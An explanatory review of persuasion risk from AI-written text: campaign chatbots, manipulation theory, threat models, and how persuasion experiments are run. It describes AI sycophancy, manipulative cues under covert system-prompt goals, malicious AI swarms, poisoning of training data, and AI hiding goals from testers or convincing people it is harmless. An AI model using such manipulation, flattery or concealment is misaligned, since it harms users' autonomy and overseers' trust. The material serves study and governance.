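# Persuasion risks from AI-written content: how human audiences are influenced, and how the risk is assessed and governed

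## What counts as a persuasion risk to human audiences

In AI safety and governance, persuasion risk is the possibility that text from an AI model changes what people believe or do, and that this causes harm. The definition applies whether or not the model has goals. It covers political messages, sales talk, health advice and long private conversations with a chatbot. For example, some candidates in the November 2026 US midterm elections are using chatbots to text voters.

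Some political campaigns use AI chatbots to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how these systems work. The campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and web pages, and the chatbot answers from that material instead of the open web. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, builds its chatbots to imitate deep canvassing, a technique that relies on long, sympathetic listening. If the client wants persuasion, the chatbot then connects what the voter has said about her life to the candidate's cause. Software from another vendor, Convos, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns can read the conversations. A Republican strategist in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) says that a person nearly always writes the opening text and the model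 takes over when the voter replies. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, says his campaign tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot.

A model composes the words here, a person reads them, and a belief or a vote may change. That is enough to bring the case into the category. Nothing in the exchange has to be false, and the model needs no stake in the race. It need not even talk to the voter itself: El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also count text that a human passes on word for word. They leave out general advice on how to be persuasive, which a human still has to turn into a message. They see a new kind of risk in such systems because a chatbot can adjust to each reply, because a long conversation lets influence build up in steps too small to notice, and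 because no human reviews most of the exchanges. (Vector has a second bot check the first one's answers.)

### Where a chatbot gets its instructions

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It writes a reply by predicting one fragment after another. Its developer then trains it further on example answers and on people's ratings of answers, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. This stage is called post-training, and it shapes the model's behaviour in every product that uses the model. A firm that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user normally never sees. The system prompt shapes the model's behaviour only in that product. A campaign's vendor can use it to set the bot's role and purpose, but usually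 has no part in the post-training.

### Fair and unfair influence

The terms below largely follow El-Sayed and colleagues and a later Google DeepMind paper that builds on their work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, by fair or unfair means | A bot texts a voter to win her support |
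| Rational persuasion | Persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can weigh | The bot sets out what the candidate's bill on data centers would require |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's ability to reason | The voter mentions that she is anxious, and the bot feeds the fear until she agrees |
| Deception | Manipulation that causes a false belief on purpose | The bot claims to be a volunteer from her street |
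| Coercion | Influence that leaves the target no acceptable alternative | The bot threatens to send the conversation to her employer unless she votes its way |
| Nudging | A change in how options appear that leaves all of them open | The bot offers a menu of replies with "Yes, remind me to vote" at the top |

In this scheme, coercion is not persuasion, because the target of persuasion can in principle resist. Some other writers include threats in "persuasion", and others limit the term to rational persuasion, so a finding that a model "persuades" people is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

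People disagree about whether nudging is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to choose one or at least put one first. Defenders of nudges infer that a deliberate choice of wording cannot be manipulative. The entry replies that the inevitable jostling on a packed subway car does not excuse a passenger who uses it as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

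El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. A less obvious case is a campaign chatbot restricted to the campaign's own material, which is less likely to invent facts but gives voters only one side. According to the encyclopedia, selecting true facts can also be manipulative, though few people would call a candidate's leaflet manipulative. The difference probably lies in voters' expectations, since they discount what a leaflet says but may not discount a chatbot that listens patiently to the same degree.

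### Harm in the attempt and harm in the result

Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a belief or an action changes. El-Sayed and colleagues attribute process harm only to manipulation, and they sort outcome harms into types, including economic and political. Outcome harm can follow from fair or unfair persuasion. For example, a model might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. A model might also use good arguments to persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal, when neither the model nor the person knows of the child's allergy. Neither example involves manipulation, so there is no process harm. A voter who sees through a guilt-tripping text and deletes it has suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

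The idea that a failed attempt still wrongs its target rests on the moral premise that manipulation always counts against an act, even when other considerations outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues express this by calling manipulation harmful *pro tanto*. One argument for this view is that manipulating someone for their own good still seems to need an excuse. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, however, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Part of the disagreement comes from his definition, which is much wider than the one in the table and includes many of the small tactful manoeuvres that ease social life.

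Whatever their philosophical view of process harm, assessors have a practical reason to track it, because they can observe how a model behaves before its release, when it has not yet harmed anyone. Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured both how often a model used manipulative cues, as a stand-in for process harm, and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, as a stand-in for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict changes in belief or behaviour, so neither measure can replace the other. A change of belief is also not the same as harm. Research ethics forbids inflicting serious harm on participants, so these experiments record small shifts and do not show what effects such shifts would have outside the study. The EU's AI Act,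 by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

### Whose aim the influence serves

Whose aim the influence serves matters a good deal when deciding what evidence to collect, although neither kind of harm depends on this. The cases fall into three groups.

In *directed influence*, a person or organisation uses a model to persuade other people. Parsi's campaign does this openly, while a fraudster who uses a model to write personalised scam emails does it covertly.

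*Unintended influence* occurs when training or product design causes a model to change people's minds, though nobody set out to do so. The standard example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. During post-training, people rate the model's answers. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training makes agreement more common, and the model tells users that they are right when they are wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that connect sycophancy with training on human feedback. They also imagine an assistant that learns of a user's doubts about human-made climate change and shows him less and less that contradicts them. Even without information about the user, a model may give a slanted answer to a neutral question about a tax because the training text or the raters leaned that way. Unintended influence can do grave harm. El-Sayed and colleagues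 mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

In the remaining group, the AI pursues an aim of its own. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) illustrates this with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* likewise distinguishes present models, which people can use to deceive and manipulate on a vast scale, from future AI agents that might do so for their own ends.

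Persuasion risk to human audiences covers directed and unintended influence. It excludes influence that serves an AI's own aims, because assessing that requires a different kind of evidence. To judge a campaign's chatbot, an assessor needs to know how much it sways voters compared with voters who didn't talk to it. The assessor also looks at what its users and suppliers did, including who wrote the system prompt, whether anyone told voters what they were talking to, and whether the vendor would accept a client who wanted lies. For a flattering assistant, the effect on people matters just as much, but the conduct to examine is the developer's, including what it rewarded in post-training. When an AI may have aims of its own, investigators have to study the model's goals, such as whether it pursues one across different settings and hides it from testers. Finding no such goals doesn't rule out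 persuasion risk, because a propagandist can use a model that has no goals and does exactly what its operator asks.

The line between a model persuading people towards somebody else's goal and towards its own blurs in at least two places, one of which is measurement. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model whose system prompt gave it a covert goal, while a comparison group read static information cards. The difference between the groups shows how far that model can move people towards a goal that somebody else chose. It is also some evidence of how far the model could move them towards a goal of its own, although it cannot show whether the model has one.

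In the same experiment, one version of the prompt told the model which manipulative cues to use. Another gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. If manipulative cues appear under the second prompt, the influence is partly directed and partly unintended, because the operator chose the aim but the method came from training. A campaign could easily end up in this position if it asked for a persuasive canvasser without specifying how it should persuade.

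Observers may also disagree about why a model flatters users. One may describe the flattery as a habit left by the ratings used in training, and another as an attempt to win approval. A transcript of compliments is not enough to tell which is right. Evidence that the model tries other ways of winning approval when compliments fail, or conceals what it is doing, would support the second explanation. The user reads the same praise either way, so its effect on them counts as a persuasion risk in both cases.

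### Manipulation without a manipulator

Unintended influence is also hard to fit into the definitions. Persuasion is influence aimed at a change, but an assistant can learn to flatter users in post-training without anyone intending it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying outputs without reference to intention. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which fits a campaign better than a flattering assistant. An assessor who applies this later wording literally will miss much of the influence that post-training can produce.

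Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, so they classify some AI outputs differently. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives a test case in which a health assistant looks through a user's purchases and outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The reproach about the meal is open, so it probably does not qualify under this definition. Critics object that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are also open, and that most people call them manipulative. Klenk adds that the definition has to specify what must stay hidden, which could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the text. If it is the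 origin, all unlabelled AI text would count as manipulation.

Robert Noggle holds that to manipulate someone is to induce a mistake, such as a false belief, a disproportionate emotion, or a choice against their own better judgement. Deep shame over one meal would count as a mistake, but a diabetic user's mild concern about it would not. The difficulty with this account is that the assessor has to say what reaction would have been fitting, which is manageable for facts about polling stations but contentious for feelings about a candidate.

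On Klenk's own account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the target any reasons. If the health assistant shames users because shaming raises compliance, it manipulates them. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the account covers effects that no one planned because it is based on a design's function instead of anyone's intention. Flattery fits the account well, since it persists because it earned good ratings, whether or not it helps people find the truth. In an earlier chapter, Klenk looks at the person influenced, arguing that Othello's beliefs would be just as much the product of manipulation if a cyborg had played Iago's part.

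All three views apply to an episode that Vector's Marty Santalucia described to CBS News. A woman who knew she was texting with a "digital assistant" told it, after half an hour or more, about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never shared the story with anyone. Susser and colleagues would ask whether she understood that the sympathetic listening was a technique and that the campaign could read her words. Noggle would ask whether she came away with a mistaken belief, perhaps about who had been listening, and Klenk would ask why the firm chose this manner of listening. An assessor can collect the disclosures, the transcript and the vendor's design notes without first choosing a theory. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends a similar approach for applied ethics, in which one identifies the particular feature that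 prompts the charge of manipulation and asks whether influence with that feature is objectionable.

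## Setting out how AI persuasion could cause severe harm

An assessor can judge whether a single exchange wronged a voter by reading the transcript and the vendor's design notes. Those documents are not enough to judge whether thousands of such exchanges could swing an election or empty people's pension accounts, so assessors write a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, to whom, and by what steps.

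### What goes into a threat model

A threat model for persuasion has six entries: the actor, the audience, the channel, what the AI model adds over existing means, the resulting harm, and whether anyone can reverse it.

The actor may not intend harm, as with the developer of an assistant that flatters users. If the actor does intend harm, the assessor has to check whether the plan is feasible. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, list four things a propagandist needs: a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text can influence. They drew up the list to show where defenders could intervene, but an assessor can also use it to test a scenario, since even a propagandist with a superb model will fail without a way to distribute its text.

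El-Sayed and colleagues list factors that can make people easier to influence, including youth, some mental health conditions, loneliness, poverty and ignorance of the subject. They add that core political beliefs are hard to change, though the damage may be greater when someone succeeds. The channel determines how long a message can be, whether the person also hears the other side, and whether outsiders can see the exchange and correct false claims, as they can in a public feed but not in a private chat.

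The fourth entry carries most of the argument, because propaganda, fraud and flattery all existed before language models. The assessor has to compare the model with what the same actor could do using hired writers and bulk email. The difference may be lower cost, or it may be a larger effect on each reader. El-Sayed and colleagues name six mechanisms that could produce a larger effect:

- trust and rapport, which a model can build through politeness, praise and mirroring
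- anthropomorphism, the impression of a human mind, which "I" and simulated feelings encourage
- personalisation, from remembering details to adapting to a psychological profile
- deception and lack of transparency, such as fake expertise
- manipulative strategies, such as scapegoating, gaslighting and pressure to conform
- alteration of the choice environment, for example with a decoy option or cherry-picked facts

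A mechanism on this list isn't necessarily unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, since someone with a history of burnout deserves to hear reasons for taking a break that fit her situation. But personalisation can also make manipulation more effective. Much of their evidence comes from research on robots, older computer programs and human persuaders. Assessors can use the list to decide what to look for, but experiments are needed to establish whether each mechanism makes a given language model more persuasive.

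For the harm entry, the same paper distinguishes economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. Its examples, most of them hypothetical, help an assessor consider harms beyond elections. In one, a mental health chatbot advises a user to avoid public places, and she ends up quitting her job. In another, a model persuades a community of farmers to use an unsafe pesticide. Autonomy harm, which is damage to people's ability to make their own informed choices, is the hardest of the eight to observe.

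### Five scenarios

| Scenario | Actor | Audience and channel | What the model adds | Main harm | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence operation | A state, a party or a firm it hires | Online communities, through accounts that pose as locals | Varied text and live replies without a large staff | Political; distrust of online speech | Platforms can delete the accounts, but an election result usually stands |
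| Open persuasion with the best system | A campaign, lobby group or seller | Voters, donors or customers, by text chat | Better conversations than a rival's staff can hold | Decisions follow access to AI instead of the strength of the case | Often, at the next election or purchase |
| Tilted assistant | The supplier, or a government that controls it | The assistant's own users, in private answers | One change affects every user | Political; autonomy | The supplier can remove the tilt, if someone detects it |
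| Fraud and radicalisation | A criminal, an extremist or a careless developer | Individuals, in long private chats | Patient personal attention at little cost | Economic; physical | Rarely |
| Gradual dependence | A developer that intends no harm | Regular users of an assistant | An adviser on every subject at any hour | Autonomy | Slowly, if people keep the skills and the wish to use them |

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shape public opinion, whether its messages are true or false. Goldstein and colleagues began their analysis at a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. They predicted that cheap machine-written text would bring in new actors, including firms that sell propaganda as a service, and make tailored articles and one-to-one chat affordable. They also expected it to remove the misused idioms and copied passages that investigators had used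 to catch earlier operations. In one small demonstration they cited, a medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. In another, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by a model and half by students, and on some topics legislators replied to both kinds at the same rate. Both tests are evidence that the text passes as human, but neither measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

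Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider accounts that coordinate themselves. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. If such accounts joined several unconnected communities, each could argue for the same conclusion in the local idiom, and they could like one another's posts. A reader would then see agreement among people who seem to have nothing in common, and would take it as evidence. That inference would be sound if the voices were independent, but one operator controls them all.

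Some of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe require no change in public opinion. A swarm could flood a journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous, and she might withdraw from public life before anyone finds out where it came from. Exposing the swarm might even help its operator, because people who learn that a crowd was fake may start to doubt real ones. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate accounts.

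In the second scenario, a group could win arguments because it has a better AI system, without using fake accounts or lies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They warn that contests now decided by motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful system. A lobby group with that system could beat a rival that has a better case. The severity depends on the gap between the best system and the next best, because AI gives neither side much advantage if both can buy similar systems.

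A supplier that biases its own assistant doesn't have to attract an audience, because users already come to it with questions. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an autocrat who gives a model extra training so that it responds to questions about his government with misleading statistics or changes the subject. A subtler supplier could have the assistant write a strong essay for one side of a dispute and a weak one for the other. Readers of a partisan newspaper all see the same page and can complain about it, but an assistant's users each see a different answer, so someone has to put matched questions to the assistant many times and compare the results to find the bias.

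Outsiders can attempt the same thing through the training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. They infer that its operators publish mainly for the crawlers that collect text for language models, hoping that the next model will repeat their claims.

Fraud and radicalisation depend on long personal attention, which used to require a person's working hours. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to ease that shortage of labour for scams as well as for disinformation. El-Sayed and colleagues' examples include personalised scams that cost many people their pensions and a user who becomes radicalised and isolated through long use of an AI companion. The companion's developer may have wanted only longer sessions. Severe harm can come from many moderate losses or from one violent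 act, and an assessor who looks only at the average user may miss the risk of the violent act.

In the last scenario, harm builds up over many conversations, none of which does damage on its own. People let an assistant help with choices about jobs and partners, and over time they may know less about their own circumstances, reason less well about them, and lose the inclination to try. El-Sayed and colleagues call these effects cognitive detachment, deskilling and inertia. They are hard to compare with the effects of existing means, because people have always relied on doctors, priests and better-informed friends, and relying on a good adviser is often sensible. But a population that consults one or two assistants is more vulnerable, because the same error or bias affects everyone at once.

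### From persuasion to expected harm

To compare scenarios, an assessor can break each one into five factors and multiply them:

expected harm = people reached × share who engage × effect per exposure × share that lasts × harm per changed belief or act

In a hypothetical example, an operation shows posts to 10 million voters, and 2% of them (200,000) read or reply. Of those, 3% (6,000) switch their vote to the other candidate, and a third of the switches (2,000) last until polling day. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 4,000. That is enough to overturn a 3,000-vote lead but not one of 50,000. Because the harm per vote depends on the margin, the assessor has to average over the margins that the race might produce.

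If a fraudster sends a million messages, 0.5% of recipients reply and 4% of those pay, he has 200 victims. At £5,000 each, they lose £1 million in total. The lasting share in this case is one, because a victim who sees through the lie the next morning has still lost the money, unless her bank can recover it.

The effect has to be expressed in the same unit as the harm. Experiments usually report how far people move on a scale of agreement, and a five-point shift on that scale does not mean that 5% of people vote differently. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the five is three times too high, the product is 243 times too high.

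AI most affects the cost of reaching people and the effect of each exposure, but its contribution to both is limited. It makes writing cheaper, but an operator still needs accounts, phone numbers or followers to reach anyone. Text that resembles ordinary posts may help accounts last longer before a platform removes them. Tailored openings and quick replies could increase engagement, though the total time people have for reading stays the same.

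The persuasive effect of each exposure depends on the channel. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human typing speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which suits a long chat on a website. A swarm that posts two-line comments would benefit little from this and would have to rely on its size and apparent consensus. The study's participants had also agreed to a conversation, which most people who receive a campaign text have not.

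A model with memory of past conversations can return to a subject the following week, which may increase the share of changed beliefs that last. But there is no obvious reason why the effect of a single message would last longer if it came from a model than if the same message came from a person. The harm per changed belief depends mostly on things outside the model, such as how close the election is or whether a bank delays suspicious payments. Targeting is an exception, because a system that picks out the loneliest or most indebted people raises the harm per changed belief even if it doesn't persuade more people.

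The formula suits one-off contacts better than long relationships. In the dependence scenario, each exposure has a tiny effect, and the hundredth conversation may have less effect than the first, or more if trust has grown. The formula also omits harm that doesn't depend on persuasion. Goldstein and colleagues note that many operations only try to distract people from an unwelcome story, and that an operation that convinces nobody can still lead people to doubt genuine news.

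### Arguments that persuasion could be catastrophic

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could do lasting damage to society even without a system that pursues its own goals, which most accounts of AI catastrophe involve. By persuasion tools he meant software that analyses audiences, selects what people read, talks to them, or coaches someone else on what to say. Such tools can learn from millions of conversations and get quick feedback on what works, which earlier propagandists could not. He expected political and religious movements to use the tools both on outsiders and on their own members, to keep them loyal. Because the largest movements would have the most money and data, he thought the likely result was fewer and stronger ideologies.

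This could lead to catastrophe indirectly. A society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including AI safety, and may be more prone to war. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation. He expected gradual change, with defences improving too, and a modest overall decline in collective reasoning. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem would turn out to matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

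A related argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2021 is that AI companions and assistants could change people's views as friends and partners do, but on a scale no one could reach by hiring people. The argument includes a reason to doubt that strangers can easily talk people into acting against their interests, since others would have exploited that weakness long ago and evolution would have favoured those who resisted. But people might come to trust an assistant because it is right about things they can check, and then believe it about things they can't. Sycophancy would meanwhile reinforce what they already thought. At the extreme, each community would accept information only from its own AI, or an authoritarian state would use such systems to keep itself in power permanently. Even in this argument, the danger ranked well below that from AI systems with misaligned goals.

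Evidence since then supports the early steps of these arguments better than the later ones. Chatbots now outperform skilled human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public. The 2021 argument's doubts about short contacts seem too strong for policy opinions, since conversations in those experiments typically lasted about 14 minutes. But nobody has shown that a model can fix an ideology in place for years, and changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

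The disagreement has since moved to whether the damage would be reversible. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, partly because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replied that the victims might not want a remedy. People a system has persuaded will resist attempts to undo the persuasion, and the system could convince them that it is harmless. This is a good objection to any scheme that counts a harm as reversible merely because someone could reverse it in principle. The objection is strongest when one system reaches nearly everyone. If several groups hold different views, those the system has not persuaded can still raise the alarm.

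### Reasons to expect less harm

Influence operations struggle to get people's attention. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Making text a hundred times cheaper would not have given those users more time to read it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the case shows the limits of operations run by human staff, which AI could help to overcome. AI could plausibly overcome limits on cost and speed of adjustment, but less plausibly the limit on readers' time. Scarce attention is therefore a strong reason to doubt the first scenario. It matters little for a tilted assistant or gradual dependence, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week.

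Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. If two campaigns have equally good systems and a voter hears both, the net effect is close to zero, however strong each one is. They do so best in public contests with two organised sides. In a private chat with a fraudster there is no opposing advocate, and users of a biased assistant may not know they need one. Even in public, the sides may be unequal. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms of AI agents could neutralise malicious ones, because platforms reward outrage and fear and honest operators won't impersonate people. Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that truth would win once every side had good tools for making arguments.

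Societies also correct their errors. Schroeder and colleagues see signs of this in growing scepticism towards unverified content and renewed interest in accountable journalism, and they expect platforms to act if fake accounts drive users away. But correction can be slow. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 1980s Soviet campaign claiming that the US government had created HIV. In a 2005 study, 27% of African Americans still believed the claim, although such a survey does not show how many believed it because of the campaign. Correction can also do harm. If people respond to crowds of fake accounts by trusting only famous or verified ones, ordinary citizens lose part of their audience.

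Some apparent threats from AI persuasion may be benefits. The lower costs that let in new propagandists also help a tenants' group that cannot afford a press office. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly labelled AI tools could draw in citizens who lack the time or language skills to take part in politics. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people also seek out persuasion, for example in education and weight management, and the strongest system in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues raised money for Save the Children. An assessor who counts only harmful uses will overstate the net damage and may recommend restrictions that most affect groups with few other ways to be heard. Whether weak actors gain overall depends on who can obtain the best systems and at what price, since a tenants' group gains little if its landlord can buy a much better system.

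## Measuring whether a model changes people's minds

Estimating expected harm requires a figure for the effect of each exposure, which researchers can get from a controlled experiment. Some people talk to a model that argues for a position, a comparison group does something else, and everyone then rates how far they agree with the position. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. If agreement averages 58 out of 100 after the persuasive chat and 50 in the comparison group, the effect is 8 points. That average effect could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

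Hackenburg and colleagues ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and recruited 295 human persuaders to compete with the AI. Their design is a useful example because a contest between AI and live human experts runs into most of the problems that these experiments face.

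### Choosing issues and participants

Before collecting data, researchers should preregister the experiment by depositing a dated plan that fixes the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the statistical analysis. Otherwise they can try many outcomes and report whichever looks best. If a treatment does nothing and they run 20 independent tests, on average one will still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Readers can catch selective reporting by comparing the paper with the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments and listed their departures from the plans in an appendix.

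The choice of issues can decide the result, because almost any persuader can change minds on a question people have never thought about, but none can achieve much where most people already agree. Researchers can also favour one side by picking issues that suit it. The experiments on attitudes used 10 UK policy positions, which the human debaters chose by vote, so any bias in the selection favoured the humans.

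Participants usually come from platforms such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and some of them let a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions and found AI help in 1% of the submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of these for payment, so they apparently noticed very few. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran small surveys with 250 people in all and found that rates of AI use varied widely by platform, from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

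Answers that participants produce with AI help can bias a result in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10% of submissions shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which help on 4.4% inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to record keystrokes, which can reveal assisted answers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, disabled copying and pasting, and excluded people who failed an engagement check graded by GPT-4.

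### Baseline, random assignment and control group

Participants first rate how much they agree with the position they are about to discuss. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings from 0 to 100. This baseline makes the estimate more precise, since people's earlier views explain much of what they say later. It also shows who has little room to move up, because someone who starts at 90 can gain only 10 points. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those three quarters of the way up. The researchers think part of this difference may be due to the second group having less room to move up.

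A baseline rating cannot replace a comparison group, because views also shift for reasons unrelated to the persuader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had each participant argue for an assigned side against a human or GPT-4. In three of the four main conditions, people tended to favor their assigned side more after the debate than before. The act of arguing may have caused this shift, but someone who saw only the before-and-after ratings would conclude that the opponents had pushed people away from the opposing view.

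Random assignment then ensures that the groups differ only by chance. If it fails, the groups often differ from the start. Random assignment is harder with live human persuaders because each can talk to only one person at a time. In the expert study, people assigned to a human had to wait longer and more often failed to get a partner. The researchers had to check that this did not explain AI's lead.

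Conversations with the same persuader are also not independent. A thousand conversations with 56 debaters say less about debaters in general than a thousand conversations with a thousand debaters would. An analysis that ignores this will report more certainty than the data justify. The statistical model in the expert study therefore has this form:

rating afterwards = baseline + issue + assigned group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + participant + chance error

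The term for the assigned group gives the persuasive effect.

What that effect means depends on the control group.

| Control group | What the difference measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The whole effect of receiving an argument | Merely thinking about the issue may account for part of it |
| Neutral chat with an AI | The effect of the persuasive content, apart from the experience of chatting | A leaflet might have done as well |
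| Static information cards | What a conversation adds to written information | The cards may persuade people too |
| Human persuader | The model's advantage over a person | The advantage depends on that person's skill, pay and preparation |

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment with 25,982 US adults, used a control group that saw no message. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one option, so their comparison probably understates the chat's total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used two comparisons: a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic and a conversation with a human persuader.

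### Instructions for the model

The system prompt largely determines what the experiment tests. Assessors need the most effective prompt available to estimate the worst a propagandist could do, but ordinary instructions to study ordinary use. When testing attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to supply information, the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so their result applies to an unusually terse GPT-4.

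Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about their partner. Neither study told people whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but about three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Those who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its side, but researchers cannot tell from the data whether the belief caused the movement or the reverse.

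### Attitude first, then behaviour

After the conversation, participants rate the position again and may then get a chance to act on it. Researchers usually ask for the rating first, since someone who has just given money may report a more favourable attitude to appear consistent. People may also give the rating they think the researchers want. Measuring an action that requires a sacrifice, such as donating money, partly protects against this.

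Attitudes and actions can also respond to different things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions, with a name and an email address, on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a neutral chat. But the chatbot versions that most improved opinions of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected, so the two effects may still be related, but the results show that a ranking of models or prompts by attitude change may be wrong for behaviour. Attitudes changed mostly among people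 who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

### Follow-up and attrition

To test whether an effect lasts, researchers contact the same people again after weeks or months and repeat the questions. News and conversations will have changed some views, but they should affect the control group equally. The main danger is that the people who return differ from those who don't. Unequal return rates between groups are a warning sign of this.

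The same problem can arise during the experiment. If people who find the AI tiresome quit, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was. A paper should therefore report how many people each group lost after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants, and in their first two experiments they lost more from the human conversations than from the AI ones. They used Lee bounds, a worst-case calculation, to test whether this difference affected their results. The analyst removes enough of the highest scores from the group that kept more people to equalise the losses, recalculates the effect, and then repeats the process removing the lowest scores instead. AI's estimated advantage stayed above zero in both cases.

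### Confidence intervals and odds ratios

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. If the interval for a difference excludes zero, researchers call the difference statistically significant. An interval that includes zero does not show that the difference is zero. If researchers estimate that a training course improves persuaders by 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, the course may be useless or worth having.

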